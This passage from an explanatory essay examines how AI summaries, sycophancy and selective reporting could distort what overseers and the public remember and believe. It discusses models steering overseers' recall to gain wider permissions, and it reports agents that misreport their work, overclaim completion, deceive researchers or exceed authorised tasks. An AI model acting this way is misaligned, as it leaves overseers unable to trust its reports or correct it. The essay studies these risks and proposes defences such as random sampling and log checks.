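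In *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018) tested whether the same thing would happen if a device chose which of the day's photographs people reviewed. They took 80 students on a campus tour and pointed out six objects at each of eight locations. Half the students then saw photographs of three objects from each of four locations, and tried to name each object and recall what the guide had said about it. These students tried to list all the objects about 15 minutes after the review and again a week after the tour.

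| Objects on the tour in the experiment by Cinel and colleagues | Recalled the same day | Recalled a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 79.8% | 65.8% |
| Not reviewed, but at the same location as reviewed ones | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| At locations with no review | 59.7% | 44.1% |

The review initially reduced recall of the neglected objects by about 7 percentage points. A week later, this loss was no longer statistically significant, but the review still improved recall of the chosen objects by about 22 points. The chosen objects made up half of what students had seen at a reviewed location, 60% of what they recalled the same day and 62% of what they recalled a week later. Selective review can therefore give people a lasting, unbalanced memory of the past even if the forgetting is brief.

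Psychologists disagree about what causes the forgetting. The mind may suppress competing memories during recall, or the practised memories may become stronger and come up first. A third explanation is a change of context, because the final test resembles the practice session more than it resembles the original event.

The forgetting can also spread between people. In *Silence Is Not Golden* (2007), Cuc, Koppel and Hirst had pairs of people study the same material, then had one person recall part of it while the other listened. Just listening made people forget related material that the speaker left out. This happened with word pairs, stories and free conversation. *Memory's Malleability* attributes the effect to listeners silently recalling the material along with the speaker. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* extends the finding to memories of the September 11 attacks,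 which are emotional and well rehearsed.

An AI system's selective account may not have the same effect. In *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 28 students watched a screen on which another student appeared to complete some of the words they had both studied. The students forgot related words, so the effect does not depend on speech. In a second experiment, the forgetting had disappeared by the next day. Students who only restudied selected words remembered those words better but did not forget the others. The partner in Chen and colleagues' own experiment sat in the same room, and they cite research in which people forgot when a real partner was present but not when they heard a recording.

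Reading an AI summary is more like restudying than listening to a partner, so the summary probably strengthens memories of what it mentions without weakening the rest. A chatbot that talks through past events might lead people to recall them along with it, but these experiments do not show whether people respond to a chatbot as they do to a person. Even between people, the effect varies. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, found forgetting only for typical members of a category, which come to mind easily. Abel and Baeuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, start from evidence that selective recall can sometimes help people remember related material.

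### A model of steered recall

Leung's economic model of persuasion shows what someone could achieve by changing only which memories people recall. It works as follows:

1. A question has two possible answers, such as whether an AI system is reliable or unreliable, and both are equally likely at first.
2. The person's memory contains some number of signals, pieces of past evidence that each favour one answer.
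3. The person recalls each signal with a certain probability. Steering raises this probability for signals that favour one answer and lowers it for the others, but it doesn't add or alter any signals.
4. The person forms a belief from the signals they recall, and allows for those they may have failed to recall.

The model assumes that the person knows how recall has been steered and reasons perfectly, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. If *f*₁(*s*) and *f*₀(*s*) are the probabilities of a signal *s* when the favoured answer is true and when it is false, then

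log odds of the favoured answer = sum of log[*f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*)] over recalled signals + correction for unrecalled signals.

The correction is zero if people are equally likely to recall every signal, but steering makes it negative. Someone who knows that good memories should have come easily will treat trouble recalling them as a bad sign, much as the students in Schwarz and colleagues' study did when they struggled to think of times they had acted assertively.

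Suppose an overseer has only one relevant memory, of a past task that went well or badly. A reliable system does well 80% of the time and an unreliable one 20%. Without steering, the overseer has a 50% chance of recalling the task, however it went. With steering, the chance of recalling it is 80% if it went well and 20% if it went badly.

If the system is reliable, the chance that nothing comes to mind is

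0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32,

and if it is unreliable, the chance is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

An overseer who recalls nothing should therefore put the probability that the system is reliable at 0.32/(0.32 + 0.68) = 0.32. The last column of the table extends Leung's model to an overseer who doesn't know about the steering and believes that good and bad memories are equally easy to recall.

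| What the overseer recalls | Chance without steering | Chance with steering | Belief if aware of the steering | Belief if unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| A task that went well | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A task that went badly | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average belief with steering | | | 0.50 | 0.59 |

For the aware overseer, the average is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as without steering. Leung proves that this holds for any pattern of steering, as long as the person corrects for it perfectly. But steering changes how often the overseer reaches a particular level of confidence. If they would widen the system's permissions only when at least 80% sure that it was reliable, steering would raise the chance that they widen them from 25% to 40%.

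The unaware overseer makes no correction when nothing comes to mind, so the average rises to 0.59. The difference matters most when the system is unreliable. Average belief in its reliability would then be 0.41 without steering, 0.38 with steering the overseer knows about, and 0.50 with steering the overseer doesn't know about. In this example, knowing about the steering more than cancels its average effect, because the overseer can then treat recalling nothing as evidence.

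### Large memories and false certainty

Awareness of the steering protects people who have few memories of the subject more than people who have many. Leung shows that steering backfires on average for the first group and succeeds for the second. People don't know how many memories they have, so they base their correction on how many they would expect to have failed to recall. Someone with few memories recalls little and knows that this is a bad sign for the favoured answer, while someone with many recalls enough favourable evidence to outweigh the correction.

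If recall is selective enough, people with large enough memories become almost certain of the wrong answer, even though they know about the steering and correct for it. This requires the recalled evidence to favour the wrong answer on average. In the example, bad tasks are four times as common as good ones when the system is unreliable, so good tasks must be more than four times as likely to be recalled. Recall rates of 0.8 for good tasks and 0.2 for bad ones are exactly at this threshold.

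Suppose instead that the recall rates are 0.9 for good memories and 0.1 for bad ones, and that an overseer has 20 good memories and 80 bad memories of an unreliable system. On average, the overseer recalls 18 good ones and 8 bad ones. Each good task multiplies the odds of reliability by four and each bad one divides them by four, so an overseer who didn't know about the steering would conclude from the ten extra good tasks that the odds of the system being reliable are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

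The aware overseer's correction depends on how many memories they expect to have. If they expect about 10, Leung's formula reduces the odds to roughly 8,600 to one, which leaves them almost certain of something false. If they expect about 100, the correction is large enough to make them sure of the truth. The error therefore depends on having many more memories than expected. It must be rare among people who know the recall rates and have a realistic idea of how much they remember, since no more than 1% of perfect reasoners who are at least 99% sure can be wrong. But someone who has read a system's reports every day for years might well underestimate how many memories they have of it.

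Leung's results for large memories depend on how the number of memories varies between people. As the number grows, the share of people with that many memories must fall at least as fast as in a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If memory size has no upper limit, the share also must not fall much faster than that. If it falls more slowly than in a Poisson distribution, recalling many memories suggests that many others were not recalled. The correction then keeps growing with the amount recalled, and steering may no longer work on everyone with a large memory. False certainty is still possible, but it requires more selective recall.

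The evidence that people behave this way is indirect. Leung cites the meta-analysis of ease of retrieval, in which experts differed from novices, and a field experiment in which people aged 65 and over made up 5% of a retailer's customers but accounted for 40% of the effect of its advertising on purchases. Older customers probably remember more about a shop, but they also differ from younger ones in many other ways.

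Demanding more confidence before making an important decision is a weak defence in the model, because steering makes very confident beliefs in the favoured answer more common. Leung also considers a politician who can either disclose evidence to a voter or steer the voter's memory. A voter who needs to be nearly certain sees only the strongest evidence, or none at all. Better evidence is a more useful defence, because steering gains almost nothing when people have many memories that would each settle the question on their own.

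### When an assistant chooses the past

In *Security and Privacy Implications of Pervasive Memory Augmentation* (2015), Davies, Friday and colleagues described a similar threat. They imagined systems that record people's lives and show them reminders. An attacker who controlled the reminders, they warned, could strengthen some memories and weaken others. Advertisers have long used general cues, such as pictures of Christmas trees, but such a system could show someone a particular moment from their own last Christmas. Davies and colleagues asked how users could tell whether someone was manipulating their memories, and suggested monitoring the reminders for unusual patterns, as a virus checker monitors a computer.

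Chatbots already repeat much of what users tell them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that 36.3% of the chatbots' messages in the conversations it examined contained a summary reflecting the user's own words. These conversations involved delusional beliefs, so the share may be lower in ordinary use. Assistants that search old emails, summarise past meetings or prepare weekly reports have more material to choose from.

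Leung's model fits these systems best when the assistant reminds the user of some events they experienced but not others. For example, a summary that mentions only the successes could steer the recall of an overseer who had read all of last month's incident reports, but for an overseer who had read none of them, it would only leave out information.

The model is less realistic about recall, because it treats each memory separately, whereas recalling one event can bring back some related events and block others. It also assumes that steering makes unfavourable memories harder to recall. The restudy results suggest that leaving a failure out of a summary may not have this effect, though it would still make the successes relatively easier to recall. Omissions also need not favour anyone. For example, most of the AI summaries that Sim and colleagues tested left out the car crash.

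The largest uncertainty is whether people correct for what an assistant leaves out. To do so, an overseer must notice that a summary lists no failures and treat this as informative. People find this hard when a summary is fluent and looks complete, and they may not know how the assistant chose its contents. Most AI use therefore seems closer to the unaware case than the aware one, but none of these studies has measured how much users correct for an assistant's selection. Publishing the selection rule could help, as could checking summaries against the full record for one-sided omissions.

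### Choosing new evidence instead of old memories

A chatbot can also mislead people with true statements by choosing which new evidence to show them. This is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot what they believe and asks for more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw examples from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws examples that would be likely if the user were right. A user who doesn't know this treats each example as independent support for their belief.

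Write *d*₀ for what the user knew at first, *d*₁ for the chatbot's example and *h* for a possible belief. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over the beliefs users might state and the examples they might receive,

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

If 30% of users have the right idea when they start, on average 30% will have it after many examples. But every user will be more confident than before, including those who are wrong.

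They tested this on 557 people using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people suspect something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave participants two more sequences, and after each one they stated their best guess at the rule and how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

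| How the sequences were chosen in the experiment by Batista and Griffiths | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By the chatbot, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot performed about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. A sequence such as 8, 10, 12 is an accurate example of the rule, but it can't show someone who suspects "increasing by two" that they are wrong. Some comparisons were unclear, and sequences that contradicted people's guesses did not work significantly better than ones that fitted them. The puzzle was abstract and nothing was at stake,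 so the effect on established beliefs could be larger or smaller.

A sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever each user already thinks, so it can push different users in opposite directions, whereas a model that steers recall to serve an aim would push everyone towards the same answer. Rereading the record can undo steered recall because the record contains the evidence that the person saw but didn't recall. Someone misled by sycophancy could reread the whole conversation and remain just as confident, because the missing evidence was never in it.

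Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic helps protect users, but not completely. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. In each round, the chatbot had two facts, each 60% likely to point to the truth, and could choose the one that best supported what the user had just said. Even when the chatbot never said anything false, sycophancy made users more likely to become at least 99% sure of a falsehood. This happened much less often to users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but still more often than to users of an unbiased chatbot.

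Among these informed users, a chatbot that only selected true facts caused more false certainty than one that could also make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection leaves fewer statistical traces for the user to notice. If so, stopping a chatbot from making things up would reduce the overall danger but make the remaining bias harder to detect.

Showing people a random sample would address both problems, since neither the model's aims nor the user's beliefs could affect what they saw. An overseer could, for example, look at ten randomly chosen past tasks before reading the system's own account of its record. People may not enjoy seeing random samples, however. In the experiment by Batista and Griffiths, 16.1% of those who saw random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sequences that fitted their guesses.

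## Could a model do this to its overseers?

In the experiments on false accounts, repetition and steered recall, researchers decided what people read and when. An AI system that set out to influence the people who check its work would have much less control. The argument that one could succeed rests on five premises:

1. Overseers judge a system partly from memory and summaries, without going back to the full record.
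2. The system writes much of what they reread.
3. The memory errors found with crime films and trivia also affect trained people judging technical work.
4. These errors change decisions.
5. A model would exploit them, whether because of its own aims, because someone told it to, or because its training rewarded it for winning approval.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

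### What overseers look at

Most evidence on how people check long pieces of AI work comes from programmers, who now hand tasks to coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves). *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and one said of the intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Afterwards they relied on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had followed its plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimming a summary for anything odd.

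Another developer in the study, by contrast, read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask in meetings how the code worked. Developers also checked more closely when they were adding to old, interconnected software than when they were building a prototype. People who decide whether to give a powerful system wider permissions have more at stake than someone preparing a demo, so they may behave more like the careful developer.

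But careful checking doesn't always work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how well users catch the mistakes of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, users and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two. The last study tested a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

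People may also retain little of what an agent did. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) had four software engineers use a coding agent to write a short script, then quizzed them immediately without letting them look back. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. Four people are too few to establish how common this is. If it is common, overseers will often need the record as well as a warning, because they never took in the details that a false account would get wrong.

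Programmers clearly rely on summaries. It is less clear how much overseers rely on memory, since these studies either tested people within one session or asked them about their habits. None followed someone who read a series of reports and made a decision weeks later. Probably few people reread months of logs before such a decision, but that is a guess.

### Who writes what they reread

A coding agent usually ends its work with a report, which the developer often reads first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such reports with logs of what the agent did in thousands of real coding sessions. The software around the agent records these logs automatically, so the agent does not write them.

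A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is reasonable, since a complete report would be as long as the log, but readers can't recover much of what is missing. A language model estimating from the report alone how often the agent had read, edited or run something scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of actions left out was also a poor sign of whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code, since it was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

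Some claims had no basis in the log. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another announced a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), but the log had no record of the agent creating it. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. They drew this sample from claims that were hard to match automatically, so it doesn't give an error rate for reports in general.

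Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. They reduced the report *R*, the plan *P* and the log *L* to sequences of action types, such as reading or writing. They then found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the report and each of the others, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with or without other steps in between. Their index is

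LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|,

where |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, then reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

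The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, but the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, then any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and the index cannot be positive. The better evidence is that in the sessions where agents departed furthest from their plans, the reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

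This is awkward for developers who use the plan as a guide. To someone who approves a plan on Monday and reads a matching report on Tuesday, the match feels like confirmation, although the log might contradict both. A week later, they might not remember whether the agent ran the tests or only planned to. Such source confusion seems likely, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied the texts, not their readers. They also caution that their data do not show intent.

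Overseers have other evidence, including the code itself and test results, but they often ask the agent to supply this too. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because these were easier to review than the code. Another asked an agent to draw a diagram of how data flowed through a set of code changes. So the amount of an overseer's evidence that comes from the system depends on who runs the tests as well as who writes the summary.

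### From crime films to technical work

Participants in the experiments on AI and memory answered questions about robberies, road accidents and police reports. Trained people judging technical work could be less vulnerable, either because they know more about their subject or because they sometimes find out soon afterwards whether the system was right.

Knowledge doesn't fully protect overseers, since repetition makes false statements seem truer even to people who know the correct facts. Developers also work outside their expertise. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month before. Another said they usually had to trust the model about libraries they had never used.

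Feedback strongly affects whom people trust, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and revise their answers. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, which was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and on it the model always argued for the wrong answer.

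| Adviser's record in the experiment by Jones and colleagues | Followed the wrong advice, with feedback | Followed the wrong advice, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so an adviser that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. With feedback, students learned to discount the bad adviser, though about a fifth still followed it. Students answered right after each conversation, and the researchers tested their trust in the adviser but not what they remembered. Trust is relevant here because people who trust a source are more likely to accept its version of something they saw.

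Once feedback had shown students that the model giving good advice was reliable, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of. Overseers who regularly confirm that a model is right about routine matters would also have good reason to trust it, which could make them easier to mislead about the one matter on which it is wrong.

Vague doubts did little to protect people. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students with the consistently wrong adviser noticed that it made more mistakes than the good one. They still followed its advice on the last question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the good adviser. Even with feedback, students who knew that an adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them.

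Some technical mistakes show up at once, as when a program doesn't run. But an overseer who wants to know whether a model would ask permission before deleting data, or whether a safety test covered the right cases, may wait months for an answer or never get one. The memory errors seen in the laboratory probably carry over best to work where feedback is this slow. However, the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues were undergraduates with little at stake, and experienced reviewers may do better. The field still lacks an experiment in which engineers review a log, read a false summary of it, and judge the system some weeks later.

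### Do memory errors change decisions?

Someone can misremember a detail and still make the same decision. Juries are a useful test, because jurors hear the evidence and then hear each other's versions of it. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues (2024) had 275 people read a transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial and discuss it online with two other jurors. The researchers scripted both of these jurors to get four details wrong. The errors favoured the prosecution, favoured the defence, or contradicted each other.

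Participants later attributed about 19% of the false details to the trial. The figure was 27% when both scripted jurors made the same error in the prosecution's favour. The kind of error did not significantly affect verdicts. About 87% of participants voted to convict both before and after the discussion, so the case may have been too one-sided for a few details to matter.

A second study used a more evenly balanced case. This time, 339 people read a transcript of other jurors' discussion. Beforehand, the two groups were about equally likely to convict, at 66% and 67%. Afterwards, 74.5% of those who had read errors favouring the prosecution would convict, compared with 49.4% of those who had read errors favouring the defence. The odds of a guilty verdict were therefore about three times as high:

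(0.745/0.255) / (0.494/0.506) ≈ 3.0.

This is a large change in an important decision, but the researchers found no sign that memory errors caused it. Participants may have just believed the other jurors. Two of the four false details concerned matters the trial had never mentioned, such as whether the complainant had bruises, so a participant could accept this false evidence without misremembering anything. The judge's warning that other jurors might distort participants' memories did not help. When participants who had received the warning summarised the judge's instructions, only 6.5% mentioned it.

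Cullen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Thorley and colleagues, which did find that people who misremembered false details as trial evidence were more likely to convict. But already being inclined to convict may instead make people more likely to misremember damning details. In Cullen and colleagues' first study, most people favoured conviction from the start and were more likely to misremember false details that supported it.

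People can also adopt an altered version of their earlier judgment, an effect called choice blindness. In the first published experiment on it, people pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other one. They usually failed to notice and explained why they had chosen it. If an AI system keeps the minutes, an overseer who rereads an inaccurate note of last month's decision might start defending a view they never held.

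Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, applied the idea to memory. They showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. One researcher secretly used stickers to alter three of each person's answers, and another then asked the person to explain them. People accepted 39% of the alterations and corrected the rest, mostly without suspecting a trick. When they filled in a second questionnaire minutes later, 68% of the answers they had accepted as altered had moved toward the altered version, while only 19% of untouched answers had changed at all.

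That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. People are more likely to accept a change to an answer they were unsure of, and they might have changed such an answer anyway. The published totals imply that people accepted and later moved toward about 27 of the 92 alterations in this analysis, or 29%. Some of that movement may also have come from wanting to look consistent, since people had just defended the altered answers to a researcher.

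Other results are weaker. Stille and colleagues describe a field study in which people accepted 41% of switched photographs of someone they had met. In follow-up experiments with filmed crimes, people accepted at most 6% of the switches, and a day later the switch had not affected whom they picked out. People also accepted only about 10% of alterations to their answers about their own past misconduct. So an overseer would probably notice a false account of an important decision, but could be less sure when the account concerned one of many routine approvals.

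False information clearly can change a close decision, but the evidence that it does so by altering memory is thin, which makes this the weakest part of the argument. The result might be different after a delay. Jurors in these studies gave their verdicts soon after the discussion, when they could still tell what other jurors had said from what the trial had established. Weeks later, an overseer might not be able to tell these apart, and a memory error could then matter more.

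### Would a model act this way?

A model can mislead people when instructed to, as GPT-4 did in the robbery experiment and GPT-4.5 did in the study by Jones and colleagues. It is harder to tell whether a model would mislead its overseers without such an instruction.

Training could encourage a model to do this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a model on human approval made it better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Participants had only a few minutes to check each answer. This early result came from models far weaker than today's, but similar problems persist.

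In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for each model to take in, and the instructions asked the agent to explain the scope of its review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap.

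| Model tested by Smyth and colleagues | Runs with unread files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

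The last three columns are shares of the runs with unread files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Nobody had pressured the agents or told them to hide anything. Smyth and colleagues compare only what the agents reported with what they did, and deliberately draw no conclusion about intent.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents that build other agents and compared their final reports with the record of their work. All nine reports contradicted by the record claimed that work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Random mistakes should sometimes make an agent's work look worse than it was. Nine reports is a small sample, but the pattern fits a bias toward appearing successful. Training could produce that bias without the agent planning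 to deceive anyone.

Misreporting also occurs in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by Tang and colleagues of problems that developers raised in their conversations with agents, including claims about actions the agent had not performed and successes it had not achieved. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes found in 20,574 sessions. Tang and colleagues identified misreporting from developers' corrections and objections, so their count omits false reports that developers believed.

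AI developers now look for this behaviour themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe the models' tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

Similar concerns contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model because of safety concerns. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported its actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,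 cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

These cases show that models can give false or incomplete reports of their work to the people who rely on them. Such reports mislead people as they read them, but none of the cases shows that a model tried to change what those people would remember later.

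There is also reason to doubt that ordinary training would teach a model to target memory. Training on human ratings usually rewards a response soon after someone reads it, but the benefits of altering memory would appear over days or weeks. It is therefore more likely to reward habits that win approval immediately and affect memory as a side effect, such as confidently claiming that a task is finished. This could change if developers trained models on judgments that users made after months of use.

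A model with a hidden aim could draw on published memory research to exploit weaknesses in its overseers' memory, even if training never directly rewarded the tactic. But it would have to slant its account in the same direction across many sessions and cause errors that served its aim, which is demanding when simpler forms of deception already work.

### Why a plain lie may be simpler

A sceptic can accept that overseers rely on summaries and still think that memory is largely irrelevant. A model that would benefit if its overseers thought the tests had passed can just tell them so. The lie works at once and doesn't depend on anyone forgetting anything, whereas influence through memory is slow and hard to target. In more than half of the runs that Smyth and colleagues conducted, agents misled their users simply by giving a false or incomplete report. In the study by Jones and colleagues,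 many students were talked out of a correct answer in five minutes or less.

The sceptic can also point out that overseers can check logs. Researchers caught false reports by comparing them with records that the models had not written. An overseer who reads the log before making a decision can correct a false memory in the same way as a lie. This works well for a specific claim, such as whether the tests ran, but less well for a general impression, such as that the system is careful, because no single line of the log could confirm or refute it.

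Comparing notes with colleagues can also help if each has read the record separately, because two reviewers are unlikely to misremember the same detail in the same way. It doesn't help if they both read the model's summary instead. In the first jury study, people attributed more false details to the trial when the other jurors agreed on errors favouring the prosecution (27%) than when they contradicted each other (16%). However, this difference was not significant among participants who had no suspicions about the discussion. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the result when they agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

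The sceptic is probably right about most present risks, because a model gains little by influencing memory while many of its false claims go unchecked. Exploiting memory would help mainly with overseers who check individual statements carefully but make larger decisions from a general impression. They can catch a lie by comparing it with the log, but a one-sided selection of true statements would pass that check. Better checking of individual claims would therefore make lying riskier without removing the advantage of selective reporting.

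A model's ordinary lies can also affect an overseer's memory, even if the model doesn't intend this. If a model falsely reports that tests ran, an overseer who later learns they never did may still think of the system as well tested because of the continued influence effect.

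## Could it shift what the public believes?

A system that set out to shift public belief would have less time with each person than it would with an overseer, but it could reach far more people. An overseer may read one system's reports every day for months. Most people come across an AI system's claims in passing, mixed in with claims from friends, broadcasters and advertisers, and few will check them against a log before deciding how to vote.

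A person could use a model to write many versions of one claim and spread them under different names. A widely used assistant could give the same false account to everyone who asks. Someone could also plant false material where chatbots will find and repeat it. These methods would rely on memory in different ways, and sometimes hardly at all.

### One claim in many versions

Spreading many versions of a claim relies on the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem truer, and on people losing track of who said what, so that one author's claim feels like common knowledge. But the first few exposures produce most of the effect, and the average effect for news headlines is small. A thousand versions would sway any one reader little more than four or five would, so the main benefit of producing more is reaching more readers.

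Two campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 are among the best-documented recent cases. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives ran a front organisation in Latin America and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or midsize. It also posted social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

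OpenAI rates the impact of influence campaigns on a scale of 1 to 6, and few score above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, its first ratings in the high-impact range. In one fake recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial.

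A denial shows that a claim travelled far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it, and the news reports mention no survey of whether people did. The operatives' own accounts are weak evidence too. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work.

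OpenAI also found that false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts, which suggests that an outlet's reputation helped more than repetition did. Someone who remembers reading an article by an invented journalist on a real news site has made no memory error, because the byline was already false when they read it. Memory would matter later if the outlet withdrew the article and the reader remembered only the claim.

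Other campaigns have achieved less. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese-origin accounts that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, and finds no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

Better automation might change this. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of cooperating AI agents could imitate the social life of a real community. In a follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) define such a swarm as agents that keep lasting identities or roles, divide up the work, coordinate and adapt. As of October 2026, they knew of no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect campaigns run jointly by people and AI to come first, with people supplying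 local knowledge and contacts. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the operators produced more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

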